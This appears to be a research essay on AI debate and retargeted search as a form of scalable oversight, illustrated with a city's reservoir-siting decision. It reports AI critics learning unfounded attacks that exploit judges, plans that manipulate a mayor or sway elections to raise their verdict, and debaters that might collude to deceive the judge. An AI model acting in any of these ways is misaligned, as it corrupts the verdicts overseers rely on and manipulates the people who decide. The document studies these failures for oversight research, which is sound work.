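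Concurrent work by Wells and others used a similar design with different models and easier problems. Kenton and colleagues summarise the result as more accurate solutions but worse exploitation of the judge by the critic. The critic learned to make harsh, unfounded criticisms, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Accuracy could still rise because training depends on how solutions rank against each other, and the ranking doesn't change if the critic lowers every score by the same amount.

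The same is true of a search over ideal verdicts, up to a point. If Bob could talk the judge out of any plan, every verdict would be close to zero and the search would have no basis for choosing between plans. And if his misleading arguments worked better against unfamiliar designs than familiar ones, the search would favour familiar designs for no good reason. Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies, as long as training produces good solutions, because at deployment they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the debate. A retargeted system still needs the debate then, because the debate's outcome is its goal.

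Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested optimisation without training by using best-of-N selection, which means generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For each of 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model scored every exchange, so the researchers could calculate which solution would be chosen with more or less selection by each player. Selecting solutions by how well they survive the most damaging critique is a small, literal version of searching for the plan with the highest ideal verdict. The experiment took a lot of compute, because the full set of exchanges required about 52,500 calls to the debating model per question.

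On the programming questions, selecting harder for the judge's approval raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a single critique removed this overfitting. Selecting the most damaging critique had no measurable further benefit on any of the three kinds of question. Arcadia Alignment calls this result inconclusive, because the measurements became noisier as the selection of critiques became stricter, and the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter. Adding a reply to the critic improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. The experiment provides some evidence that an opponent helps, but none that an optimal opponent helps more.

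A rebuilt version of the digit game shows optimal play more clearly. The experimenters used six sets of images, made from three collections, and a judge that saw only four of the 36 squares in each image. They trained the judge on randomly chosen squares and then kept it unchanged. In consultancy, one agent named what the image showed and revealed the four squares that best supported its answer. In debate, an opponent chose half of the revealed squares to make the judge doubt that answer. The experimenters varied the agents' strength with a quantiliser, a rule that ranks the options and picks at random from the top fraction. The weakest agents chose squares at random, and the strongest played perfectly.

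As the agent grew stronger, the answers it chose in consultancy became less accurate on all six sets, by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points. In debate, accuracy stayed roughly flat. With perfect play, debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points. In the weakest selection, the agent gives the answer that the judge favours on average over random squares. Debate improved on this by less than one point on four sets and by at most 2.9 points on the other two, even at the strength where it did best. The opponent seems mainly to have kept the agent away from the rare combinations of squares that mislead the judge, without helping the judge to solve anything harder. When the experimenters trained the judge on the squares that the agents actually chose, debate no longer had a clear advantage over consultancy.

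Random squares are unusually good evidence because most of them show part of the right digit. A judge would learn very little from random lines of a reservoir site's geological records, so choosing the evidence well could matter much more there.

All of these experiments trained or selected answers against an actual judge, whereas a retargeted search uses only a representation of what the judge would conclude. The selection effect still applies, because it requires only a score with errors and a search for the highest score. The Arcadia Alignment experiments and the image debates are the closest comparisons, since they used search without training.

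During training, a model can discover a trick by accident, and the reward makes it more common. This gradual learning doesn't carry over directly to a retargeted search, which earns no reward from the judge. The search exploits a weakness in the judge only if the model's estimate of the verdict reflects that weakness. A more accurate estimate therefore brings more of the judge's errors into the search, while a less accurate one leaves some of them out but adds errors of its own, which the search also selects for.

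Retargeting also doesn't erase what the model learned before the edit. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince their judge generalised to new problems more easily than learning correct mathematics did. They suggest this is because a judge's exploitable errors may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If earlier training had taught a model to exploit such errors, its heuristics could still produce plans that invite them. And if one misleading argument works for most plans, large errors in the judge's favour will be more common than the one in 200 in the example.

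### Plans that change the judge

Suppose the target is what the city's mayor will conclude on the day the reservoir is full. A plan that includes a long campaign to win the mayor over could get a higher verdict than a better plan without one. This wouldn't be an error in the model, because the plan would lead to a high verdict. If the debate were held today, Bob could object to the campaign and the mayor would probably mind it, but in a debate held afterwards, the campaign would already have changed the mayor who hears the objection.

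Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation alone can change people's actions as well as their opinions. In their last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. A conversation with an AI system raised donations by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single short conversation would therefore have little effect on a verdict due years later, but a system that advises the mayor every week would have many more opportunities to persuade.

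Besides persuading the mayor, a plan could limit what the mayor learns about the reservoir. If the target refers to "the mayor" without naming a person, a plan could also help a more agreeable candidate win the next election. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* raises a similar concern about algorithms that can modify their environment, such as recommendation systems that make their users addicted.

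The obvious precaution is to define the judge as the mayor on a date before the system started planning. No plan can change what the mayor was like on that date, so influencing the mayor later has no effect on the verdict. Arguments that would mislead this judge can still affect the hypothetical debate, even if nobody actually hears them.

Researchers would have to make sure they attach the search to the dated concept, "what the mayor would have concluded last January", rather than to "what the mayor will conclude". The two give the same answer for nearly every plan and differ most for plans that would change the mayor. A test of the edit has to include such plans, or it could pass a system that has a reason to manipulate the mayor. A drawback of the dated concept is that it ignores any honest change of mind after that date.

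### Better judges, weaker searches and room for error

Because nobody has to hold the debate, the definition can specify a judge who would be unavailable in practice, such as the same mayor with a year to study the transcript, or a panel of a thousand engineers. Averaging over a large panel would remove errors that differ between judges, but not errors they share. In the example with normal errors, if shared errors account for half of the variance, adding judges would raise the chosen plan's benefit from about 2.3 to at most about 2.6.

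How the judge approaches the debate also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that a critic helps only if, among other things, the judge treats the critic's position as a claim to verify. A definition could stipulate a judge who does this, and who never tires or responds to flattery. But each stipulation makes the judge less like anyone whose verdicts the model has seen, so the model has less evidence for its estimates, and developers can't consult such a judge to check them. In the extreme case, the judge is never wrong. For factual questions, targeting that judge's verdict is the same as targeting the truth, and the debate adds nothing.

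Another approach is to search less hard. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 10% of plans can make any given plan at most ten times as likely as it would be under a purely random choice. In the example where one plan in 200 completely fools the judge, the top 100 of 1,000 plans would include about five such plans, so the chance of picking one is about 5% instead of nearly 100%. The average benefit is about 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the plan with the highest score. But if no plan fools the judge, quantilising reduces the benefit from 2.9 to about 1.6. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the tail of the error distribution, the part developers know least about.

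Quantilisers also depend on the plans they start from. If one plan in ten fools the judge, the top 10% will consist almost entirely of such plans, and picking among them at random doesn't help. A more common way to limit optimisation in training is to penalise a model for departing far from its earlier behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that when the error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an extremely high reward while staying close to its earlier behaviour, and be no more useful than before.

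In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, Geoffrey Irving proposes changing the rules of debate so that a limited number of errors by the judge can't decide the outcome. The proposal assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which. Bob, who is arguing against Alice's claim, may therefore choose any set containing at most a fraction ε of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives errors on any such set.

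Under this rule, site C would lose, because Bob would overrule the judge on rainfall and the case for the site would fail. Site B would survive if several independent considerations supported it. A good plan that depended on one narrow question would also lose.

The rule is hard to apply because it requires choosing the set of questions that ε is a fraction of. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters might steer the debate towards strange questions that lie almost entirely within that 1%. A commenter on the post raises the opposite problem. If ε is a fraction of all possible questions, the few that bear on any one dispute are a tiny share, so Bob can overrule the judge on all of them. For example, he could overrule every answer about the rock beneath a dam, so no site could win because of its rock.

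Setting the value of ε is difficult too. Developers could estimate it by giving a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, but they would need to know which questions to sample. A commenter below the post also suggests raising ε until the system stops making progress and then lowering it slightly. This would set ε according to what the system needs to be useful rather than how often people are wrong, and the commenter admits that the option "isn't amazing".

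Bob also needs a short way to describe his set of questions, because listing them all would take too long. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, question by question, whether to overrule the judge. The copy returns to its saved state before each question, which keeps its answers consistent, but it must have worked out its whole strategy in advance. It is unclear how well the rule works for bounded debaters.

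In a retargeted system, the rule would become part of the definition of the verdict. Applying it would take no human time, but the model would also have to estimate the effect of Bob's best choice of questions. The search would also make the choice of distribution more important. Even if debates about ordinary plans rarely depended on questions that people get wrong, a search through many plans would favour plans whose debates did. ε would have to reflect the judge's error rate on the questions that decide the highest-scoring plans, and nobody can sample those questions before the search has run.

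## Questions that no debate settles

A judge who favours site C because of a false belief about rainfall has made a mistake, and would admit it on learning the facts. But some verdicts involve no mistake, and a different judge could reach the opposite verdict for equally good reasons, as could the same judge if the debaters spoke in a different order. The formula for the ideal verdict still gives the plan a number in these cases, and the search uses that number to rank the plan.

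### Why a verdict can be missing or arbitrary

Sometimes the evidence doesn't decide the question. In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman imagines two people who disagree about which team won the World Series in 1955. Each finds an equally trustworthy reference book that supports their answer. Feldman argues that both should suspend judgment until they have a reason to doubt one of the books. A city would be in the same position if two careful histories disagreed about how long the region's worst drought lasted and the original records had burned. A longer debate helps only if a debater has evidence that didn't fit into the shorter one.

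The question can also be vague. Suppose the council wants a reservoir that leaves the valley's villages "intact", and one plan floods two barns at the edge of a village. If the council had a view about barns, a longer debate could bring it out. Otherwise the judge has to decide whether the barns count, and either answer could be reasonable. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran into a similar problem with physics puzzles in their late 2019 debate experiments, described in *Writeup*. While preparing the dishonest side's case, they sometimes realised that the puzzle was underspecified and that a different answer was also reasonable.

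Judges can also differ in their basic values. One thinks a city shouldn't flood graves to get cheaper water, and another thinks the needs of living people come first. They may agree about the age of the graves, how many descendants visit them and what the water would cost. A longer debate would correct any factual errors behind their views, but philosophers disagree about whether it could do more.

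Finally, the verdict can depend on the order or framing of the arguments. Order can matter even if the judge gives each argument the same weight whenever it comes. Suppose Alice has time for one argument in favour of a plan and Bob has time for one against it. The judge's scores, which are invented, depend only on which two arguments they choose:

| | Bob argues about wildlife | Bob argues about noise |
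|---|---|---|
| Alice argues about flooding | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Alice argues about cost | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If Alice speaks first, Bob can pick the more damaging reply, and the best score she can get for the plan is 0.3. If Bob speaks first, Alice picks the reply, and the plan scores 0.7. If they speak at the same time and choose at random in the best proportions, the plan scores 0.5 on average. A longer debate would remove the effect of speaking order, because both debaters would have time to make all their arguments.

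Debate may not help with a judge who gives extra weight to whatever comes last, or whose opinion depends on who describes the problem first. Barnes and colleagues found that a dishonest debater could break a problem down in a misleading way and then make claims that were each true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they presented their own. They therefore changed the rules so that both debaters wrote at the same time, and each made their own case and attacked the other's.

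### How far the repairs reach

Barnes and colleagues looked for puzzles with one clearly right answer, and told judges to assume that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and truthful. In a debate about graves, both debaters may be sincere, so a judge who followed that instruction could wrongly treat one of them as dishonest. The repairs from this work therefore help with some unsettled questions much more than others.

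One repair is to have judges decide which of two answers is better instead of whether a claim is true. Barnes and Christiano did this because some claims, such as "The King of France is bald", are not clearly true or false, since France has no king. For the question about the village, "It floods two barns but no houses" is a better answer than a plain yes or no, and the judge can choose it without defining "intact". This handles many vague questions, but not the one about the graves, where the better answer depends on what the judge cares about. The debaters could also argue about which answer was better in light of everything said in the round. This gives some protection against slanted framing, because a debater can object when a series of true claims gives a misleading impression.

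For ambiguous puzzles, Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer", a person who could explain what the puzzle meant but didn't see the debate. The council could play this role for the reservoir, but if it had never thought about barns, its answer would be a new decision.

Cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent, deals with debaters who change what their words mean during a debate. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it overflow, but that doesn't happen. The debater could switch between these two meanings of "its displacement"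 depending on the objection.

The saved copy can't tell which step is under attack. If the copy sticks to one meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that fails on that meaning. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about this method but thought an evasive debater might still find a way around it. The method also applies only to the debaters' own words, and can't supply a meaning for "intact" that the council never had.

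Another rule makes debaters give up a small part of their score to open another round. Barnes and Christiano added it because, when a random draw decided who chose the next topic, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never reach a point that the judge could assess. If neither debater will accept the deduction, the debate ends, possibly with the question still open. The size of the deduction also affects which arguments the judge hears. If opening a round takes 0.02 off a debater's score and a point about the graves would add only 0.01, nobody will raise it.

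Scoring rules help debaters state their uncertainty honestly. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. The higher number looks better 98% of the time, so rewarding debaters for winning encourages overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano instead score how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probability over the other's. With natural logarithms, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 when the claim is true but loses about 5.3 when it is false, so the honest debater comes out about 0.09 ahead on average. This works well when the evidence is incomplete, because a debater who says "50%" can be rewarded for it. However, it requires an outcome to score against. Later events can show whether rock leaks, but not whether graves matter more than cheap water. On the second question, the debaters could only be scored against the judge's opinion,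 which would reward them for predicting the judge.

The judge also needs a policy for debates that end before anyone has proved anything. The judge could vote for the side that seems more likely to be right, but then exposing a lie may not win the debate, since a debater can lie about a detail and still be right about the plan. Alternatively, the judge could rule against the first debater caught in a falsehood, or accept every claim that nobody has refuted, which favours whoever speaks last. Suppose Alice defends a site but misstates the date of a survey, and Bob exposes this but has no other objection. Given the same transcript, a judge who votes for the side more likely to be right may approve the site, while a judge who punishes any falsehood will reject it.

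One objection to having the judge vote for the side that seems more likely to be right is that it gives debaters little reward for good arguments while they are still learning. This doesn't matter in a retargeted system, which isn't trained on the verdict. Another objection still applies because it concerns optimal play. If the judge already trusts Alice, she gains nothing by explaining her reasons, and every explanation gives Bob something to attack.

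A possible remedy is for the judge to assume that a debater could have defended any unchallenged claim for the rest of the debate. If the debaters could have defended two conflicting claims equally well, the judge gives little weight to either. An answer of "I don't know, but I suspect so" then wins against "definitely" when the evidence is thin. This remedy suits the question about the drought. But on the question about the graves, both sides could defend their values for as long as the debate lasted, so the judge would have to rely on her own values.

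### Deep disagreement

Philosophers call disputes like the one about the graves deep disagreements. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 2005; first published in 1985) begins with two people who disagree about which way to drive. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other doesn't want the ice cream to melt. They can argue because they agree about so much else, including the local roads and how unpleasant rotten fish is. Fogelin thinks every genuine argument needs a shared background of beliefs and preferences, and shared ways of settling disputes, such as looking up a baseball record.

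A deep disagreement arises when people differ about the background itself. One of Fogelin's examples is racial quotas. Opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, so quotas are unfair to people who never gained from discrimination. Supporters assume that one group can have a claim against another. The two sides can accept the same history and statistics, reason carefully and without prejudice, and still disagree. Fogelin quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion" and concludes that argument can't resolve such disputes.

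If he is right, this is a serious problem for a target based on optimal debate, because perfect debaters keep arguing after they run out of reasons. The verdict on a deep question would depend on which side could better persuade this particular judge. No fact could show that the judge was wrong, as one could with the false belief about rainfall.

Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, replies that shared beliefs are a product of debate more than a condition for it. People who can't settle a question now can still find weaknesses in each other's views, revise their own and negotiate a position they can accept. He saw signs of this in the dispute about quotas and thought it might be likely that people could resolve it in future. But he doesn't guarantee that views will converge. The process he describes also takes years and changes the people involved, whereas the formula for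 the ideal verdict has a fixed judge and a limited number of statements.

Björkholm (2025), in *Deep moral disagreements and defective contexts*, is more pessimistic about further argument. She describes deep disagreements as those where any attempt at resolution just reveals new points of disagreement. One of her examples is abortion, which Fogelin also used forty years earlier. The persistence of that disagreement is some evidence against convergence, but it is weak because public arguments about abortion are nothing like optimal debate.

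Feldman thinks deep disagreements do have a rational resolution. If the evidence favours neither side, both should suspend judgment, as with the World Series. He accepts that this resolves the disagreement but not the issue. Henderson (2020) objects in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* that Feldman's solution produces only consensus, whereas Fogelin was concerned with the lack of substantial common ground. Suspending judgment also doesn't settle whether the city should build.

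Melchior (2023), in *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, suggests that it is more practical to ask directly whether the parties in such cases have a rational way to resolve their disagreement. He considers a creationist and a scientist who disagree about the age of the Earth because they trust different sources. If both trusted a religious leader who was also a trained geologist, that person's answer would end the disagreement. Similarly, two judges who disagree about the graves might both accept a decision by the descendants of the people buried there.

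The definition of the debate would have to let the judges consult the descendants. The philosopher Larry Wright distinguishes the claim that argument can't resolve some disputes from the stronger claim that those disputes have no rational resolution. The weaker claim is already a problem for a judge who has only the debaters' arguments.

### Two judges and four rules

Suppose the definition of the verdict names two judges, and each would hear an optimal debate about every plan. Judge 1 would give flooding the burial ground an approval of 0.9, and judge 2 would give it 0.1. At another site, nobody has drilled into the rock or can say whether it holds water, so both judges would give that plan 0.5. The city could also keep taking water from the river.

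| Plan | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the burial ground | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Build at the undrilled site | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep using the river | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two reservoir plans have the same average, but they need different responses. Suppose drilling is equally likely to change both judges' scores for the undrilled site to 0.9 or to 0.1. If the city drills first, and floods the burial ground only if the rock is bad, the expected average is 0.7 (half of 0.9 plus half of 0.5). Drilling wouldn't reduce the judges' disagreement about the graves. A search that receives only the averages can't identify which site is worth investigating.

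A single judge's score can hide the same difference. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a set-up in which a judge who is 75% confident in one debater's answer gives that debater a small reward and the other a small penalty. A confidence of 50% would presumably favour neither debater, whether the judge knew nothing or was torn between two values.

The system therefore needs a rule for unsettled verdicts. Four possible rules lead to different choices, and each depends on a value judgment:

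| Rule | Choice | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Average: choose the plan with the highest average | A tie between the two sites, or the burial ground if judge 1's score rises to 0.91 | One person's strong approval can outweigh another's strong objection |
| Worst judge: choose the plan with the highest lower score | The undrilled site | Avoiding strong objections matters more than winning strong approval |
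| Abstain: build only if both judges give at least 0.6, and otherwise ask people | No plan until people decide | Delay is acceptable, and the people asked have the right to decide |
| Default: use the same threshold, but otherwise take a fixed action | The river | The existing arrangement needs less justification than a change |

Averaging also assumes that the judges use the scale in the same way. If judge 2 avoided extreme scores and gave 0.3 to a plan she strongly opposed, the burial ground would average 0.6 and win outright. Some objections may not fit on the scale. Caprioglio Panizza (2025), in *Deep Moral Disagreement and Unthinkable Possibilities*, argues that most deep moral disagreements arise because each side finds certain actions unthinkable. If judge 2 finds flooding graves unthinkable, it makes little sense to let judge 1's high score offset her 0.1.

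The worst-judge rule gives weight to such objections but becomes unworkable with a large panel. If each member independently has a 1% chance of strongly objecting to a plan, about 37% of plans will get past a panel of 100 without a strong objection, but only about one in 23,000 will get past a panel of 1,000.

Abstaining is the closest of the four to Feldman's suspension of judgment. But the city still needs water while people decide, so until they do, abstaining has the same effect as defaulting to the river. The default rule keeps the river even though both judges prefer the undrilled site. This might be sensible if the river is reliable and drilling could do serious harm, but not if the river is drying up.

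The judges' scores may also change if they learn of each other's verdicts. *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview* (Ranalli, 2020) describes two views of how people should respond to deep disagreement. On the conciliatory view, they should give the other side's principles some weight and become less confident in their own. On the steadfast view, they can sometimes rationally keep their principles. If both judges were conciliatory and gave each other's view equal weight, they might both score the burial ground at 0.5. Even the worst-judge rule would then treat it the same as the undrilled site. To tell conflict from ignorance, the system would need the judges' scores from before they confer.

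A search through many plans will also exploit arbitrary decisions. If the judge decides that a village with two flooded barns is still intact, the search will favour plans that flood exactly two barns whenever this saves money. If the verdict depends on wording, the search could generate ten descriptions of the same reservoir and keep the one with the highest verdict. If the verdicts on these descriptions are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the ten will be about 0.65 on average. This resembles exploiting a judge's errors, except that there may be no correct verdict to compare the ten against.

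### Choosing a judge instead of a list of values

A deliberative target reduces the need to choose the system's values in advance, which is one argument for it. A debater can raise the burial ground even if the designers never thought of it, but somebody still has to decide how much it matters. The city will flood the burial ground if it names judge 1 but not if it names judge 2, so it settles the question by choosing the judge before the debate begins, even if it doesn't realise this.

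The choice of a judge and a rule for disagreements makes no difference to questions on which all reasonable judges would agree. Any of them would reject a site once they knew that its rock leaked. In that respect it is a smaller choice than writing a list of values, and a defender could argue that it is much smaller overall and also more visible. But a search returns only one plan, so if the judges agree about 990 out of 1,000 plans and the other ten include one judge's favourite, the choice of judge can still determine what the city builds. That choice also affects every later decision the system makes, whereas the council could correct one item on a list of values without changing the rest.

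The claim about visibility is also only partly right. Residents can see who the judge is, and they have experience of arguing about who should make decisions, but they can't see how that judge would rule after optimal debate. They would probably protest against a list that gave no weight to burial grounds, but probably not against naming "the mayor, as of last January" as the judge, though this could have the same effect. They are even less likely to notice the rule for disagreements, since taking an average sounds like a technical detail.

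Developers could test how much these choices matter before they edit a system. They could hold real debates about disputed plans in front of several possible judges and count how often the winning plan changes with the judge or the rule. If the winner rarely changed, the defender's reply would be much stronger. They could also repeat the debates at different lengths to test whether judges' views converge. Lugg's account suggests that judges would disagree about fewer plans after longer debates, while Björkholm's suggests that they would keep finding new points of disagreement. The debaters would be far from optimal, so the trend in disagreement as debates got longer would be more informative than the amount at any one length.

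## Whether a debate simulated inside the model deserves more trust than a real one

A city could hold real debates about the last few sites on a shortlist, but a search may compare thousands. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave human judges short debates of up to 600 words, and even these take two or three minutes to read. At that rate, one person would need more than 400 hours to judge one debate for each of 10,000 sites. A retargeted search therefore has to use the model's own estimates of the verdicts, and how far people should trust those estimates depends partly on how the model produces them.

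### Three ways to estimate a verdict

The quickest way for a model to estimate a debate's outcome is to recall similar cases. A model that has read about hundreds of disputed dams can rate a new site by how people judged similar ones. This estimate uses no arguments about the new site itself, so it won't reflect a flaw that none of the similar sites had.

The model could also weigh the arguments in its hidden activations, without writing anything down. In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) found a faint version of this in language models labelling statements true or false. They translated the activations at each layer into a leaning towards "true" or "false", and treated these leanings as arguments that support or attack one another. A formula for combining them gave the same label as the model in up to 97% of cases. But they call the leanings arguments only metaphorically, and a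 leaning towards "false" doesn't state an objection that another argument could answer.

A network's number of layers also limits how many replies and counter-replies it could work through before producing its next word. Looped transformers relax this limit by passing the activations through the same layers several times. OpenAI used this design in its Astra model, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Several safety experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning steps.

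Finally, the model could write out the debate in the reasoning text that many models now produce before they answer. Some of this text already resembles a debate. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared such texts on 8,262 problems. After allowing for the length of the text, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, was about 21 percentage points more likely to shift between perspectives than a conventional model built on the same base. An AI rater identified five distinct voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about one chemistry problem, including a sceptic who kept re-examining the assumptions. In a separate experiment, smaller models began to question themselves and change perspective when training rewarded only correct answers and formatting.

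These patterns seem to help. Kim and colleagues found a direction in a smaller model's activations that corresponds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening it made the model's text more argumentative and raised the model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 27.1% to 54.8%. But anyone can check the puzzle's answers, and the model doesn't have to predict a judge's reactions.

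### Comparison with an actual exchange

The table compares the three methods with a debate in which two AI systems argue before a person.

| | Recall | Debate in activations | Debate in reasoning text | Actual debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent rewarded for finding errors | None | None | A role with no reward of its own | Yes, if developers train one |
| Judge's real answers | Only on past cases | Predicted | Predicted | Yes |
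| Record that others can inspect | None | Activations, which require interpretability tools | Text, which may not show what produced the estimate | Transcript and verdict |
| Correction through training | From past verdicts, if the model trained on them | None aimed at the debate itself | Usually only through the final answer | From each new verdict |
| Cost per plan | Very low | Low, or moderate with repeated passes | Moderate | High, because it takes a person's time |

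The voices in a reasoning model don't compete for reward, because training reinforces the whole text when the final answer is right. It therefore favours objections that help the model reach right answers. These objections may be more honest than those of the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues, which learned to attack correct solutions because this earned more reward. But such training works only when the trainers know the right answer, and nobody knows how an optimal debate about a reservoir would turn out.

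Besides costing less, a simulated debate exposes no real judge to persuasion. If the mayor read a thousand debates between highly persuasive systems, her opinions might shift even if she judged every one correctly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else a debate conveys to its reader.

Human patience doesn't limit the length of a simulated debate either. Simulated debaters could exchange a million words about the geology of one valley, and the simulated judge wouldn't lose concentration. But nobody has observed a person judging a debate that long, so the model would have to extrapolate from judges who read far less. Its predictions would probably be least accurate for very long debates, which are the ones that benefit most from simulation.

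No part of the model has to be rewarded for winning debates, either, so the model may never learn the most effective ways to mislead a judge. Its estimates of a debate's outcome would then leave out those tactics, and the city might welcome this error if the model overlooked misleading arguments equally on both sides.

### Whether shared weights make a difference

An obvious objection to simulation is that both debaters share the model's blind spots. If the model never learned that a certain kind of limestone dissolves in water, the simulated Bob won't object to the rock, so the simulated Alice won't have to defend it.

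Real debates between AI systems usually have the same weakness, because both debaters share weights. Kenton and colleagues used copies of one model as solver and critic, and Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. Shared weights therefore don't distinguish simulated debates from the real ones researchers now run. They can even help, because a debater with the same knowledge as its opponent can identify claims that contradict that knowledge.

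A more important difference is whether the debaters have separate information. Kenton and colleagues had each player reason in a marked passage that neither the other player nor the judge could see. In a single reasoning text, Bob can see everything in Alice's part, including any private doubts. This gives him more to attack, but he may also adopt her assumptions. He also can't cross-examine her, because there is no separate copy of Alice to question. A model could avoid this by simulating each debater in a separate text, and the simulation would then differ from an ordinary debate only in its judge.

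Using separate copies of a model doesn't guarantee real opposition. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that debate assumes both sides will argue in earnest, while advanced systems might collaborate to deceive the judge. Developers can at least give two copies opposite rewards and look for signs of collusion. But when the debate takes place within one reasoning text, the same process writes both parts, and any bias it has towards a plan can affect how hard Bob attacks that plan.

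In an actual debate, developers could also replace Bob with another company's model. Some evidence suggests that such variety helps. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. During the discussion, the accuracy of panels drawn from several models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be chance. The judges on the varied panels also had different personas, so the different models may not account for all of the benefit.

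*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. On one test, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for copies of a Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Judges from different companies didn't make independent errors either, at least when they all received the same prompt.

These correlations limit how much information a large panel of judges can add. With a correlation of 0.7, nine judges provide about as much independent information as 1.4 judges, and a thousand provide hardly more. If a definition names a thousand engineers as the judge but one model predicts all their answers, the predictions may contain little more information than a prediction of one engineer's answer. Asking the model to imitate engineers with different backgrounds could lower the correlation, but it can't supply knowledge the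 model lacks.

### What a critic has to add

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal measured when a critic helps a judge. They tested five pairs of models. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The consultancy version had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from example grids.

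They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises right solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed some of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
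|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

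The gain for the largest Qwen model is the least robust of the three. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy and the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Extra computing power doesn't seem to explain the gain, because adding a second consultant didn't eliminate it.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected right solutions about as often as before. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give an example in *When does debate help a weak judge?* A program had to decide whether the sizes of all the branches in a tree-shaped network of n points could add up to s. The proposer's program ruled out only totals below n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample cases and approved the program. When a critic gave the correct minimum, the judge tried three points with a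 total of 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

Two conditions separated the three successful pairs from the others. The critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. The judge also had to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In one failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The judge dismissed the objection after producing a table of checks in which it credited the program with a special rule for that case that the program didn't contain. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

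Later rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This suggests that a simulation could take little compute, with one proposal, one critique and one prediction of the judge's response. However, these tasks have answers that a single counterexample can disprove. The experiment didn't cover questions such as whether cheap water justifies flooding graves, which a single counterexample can't settle.

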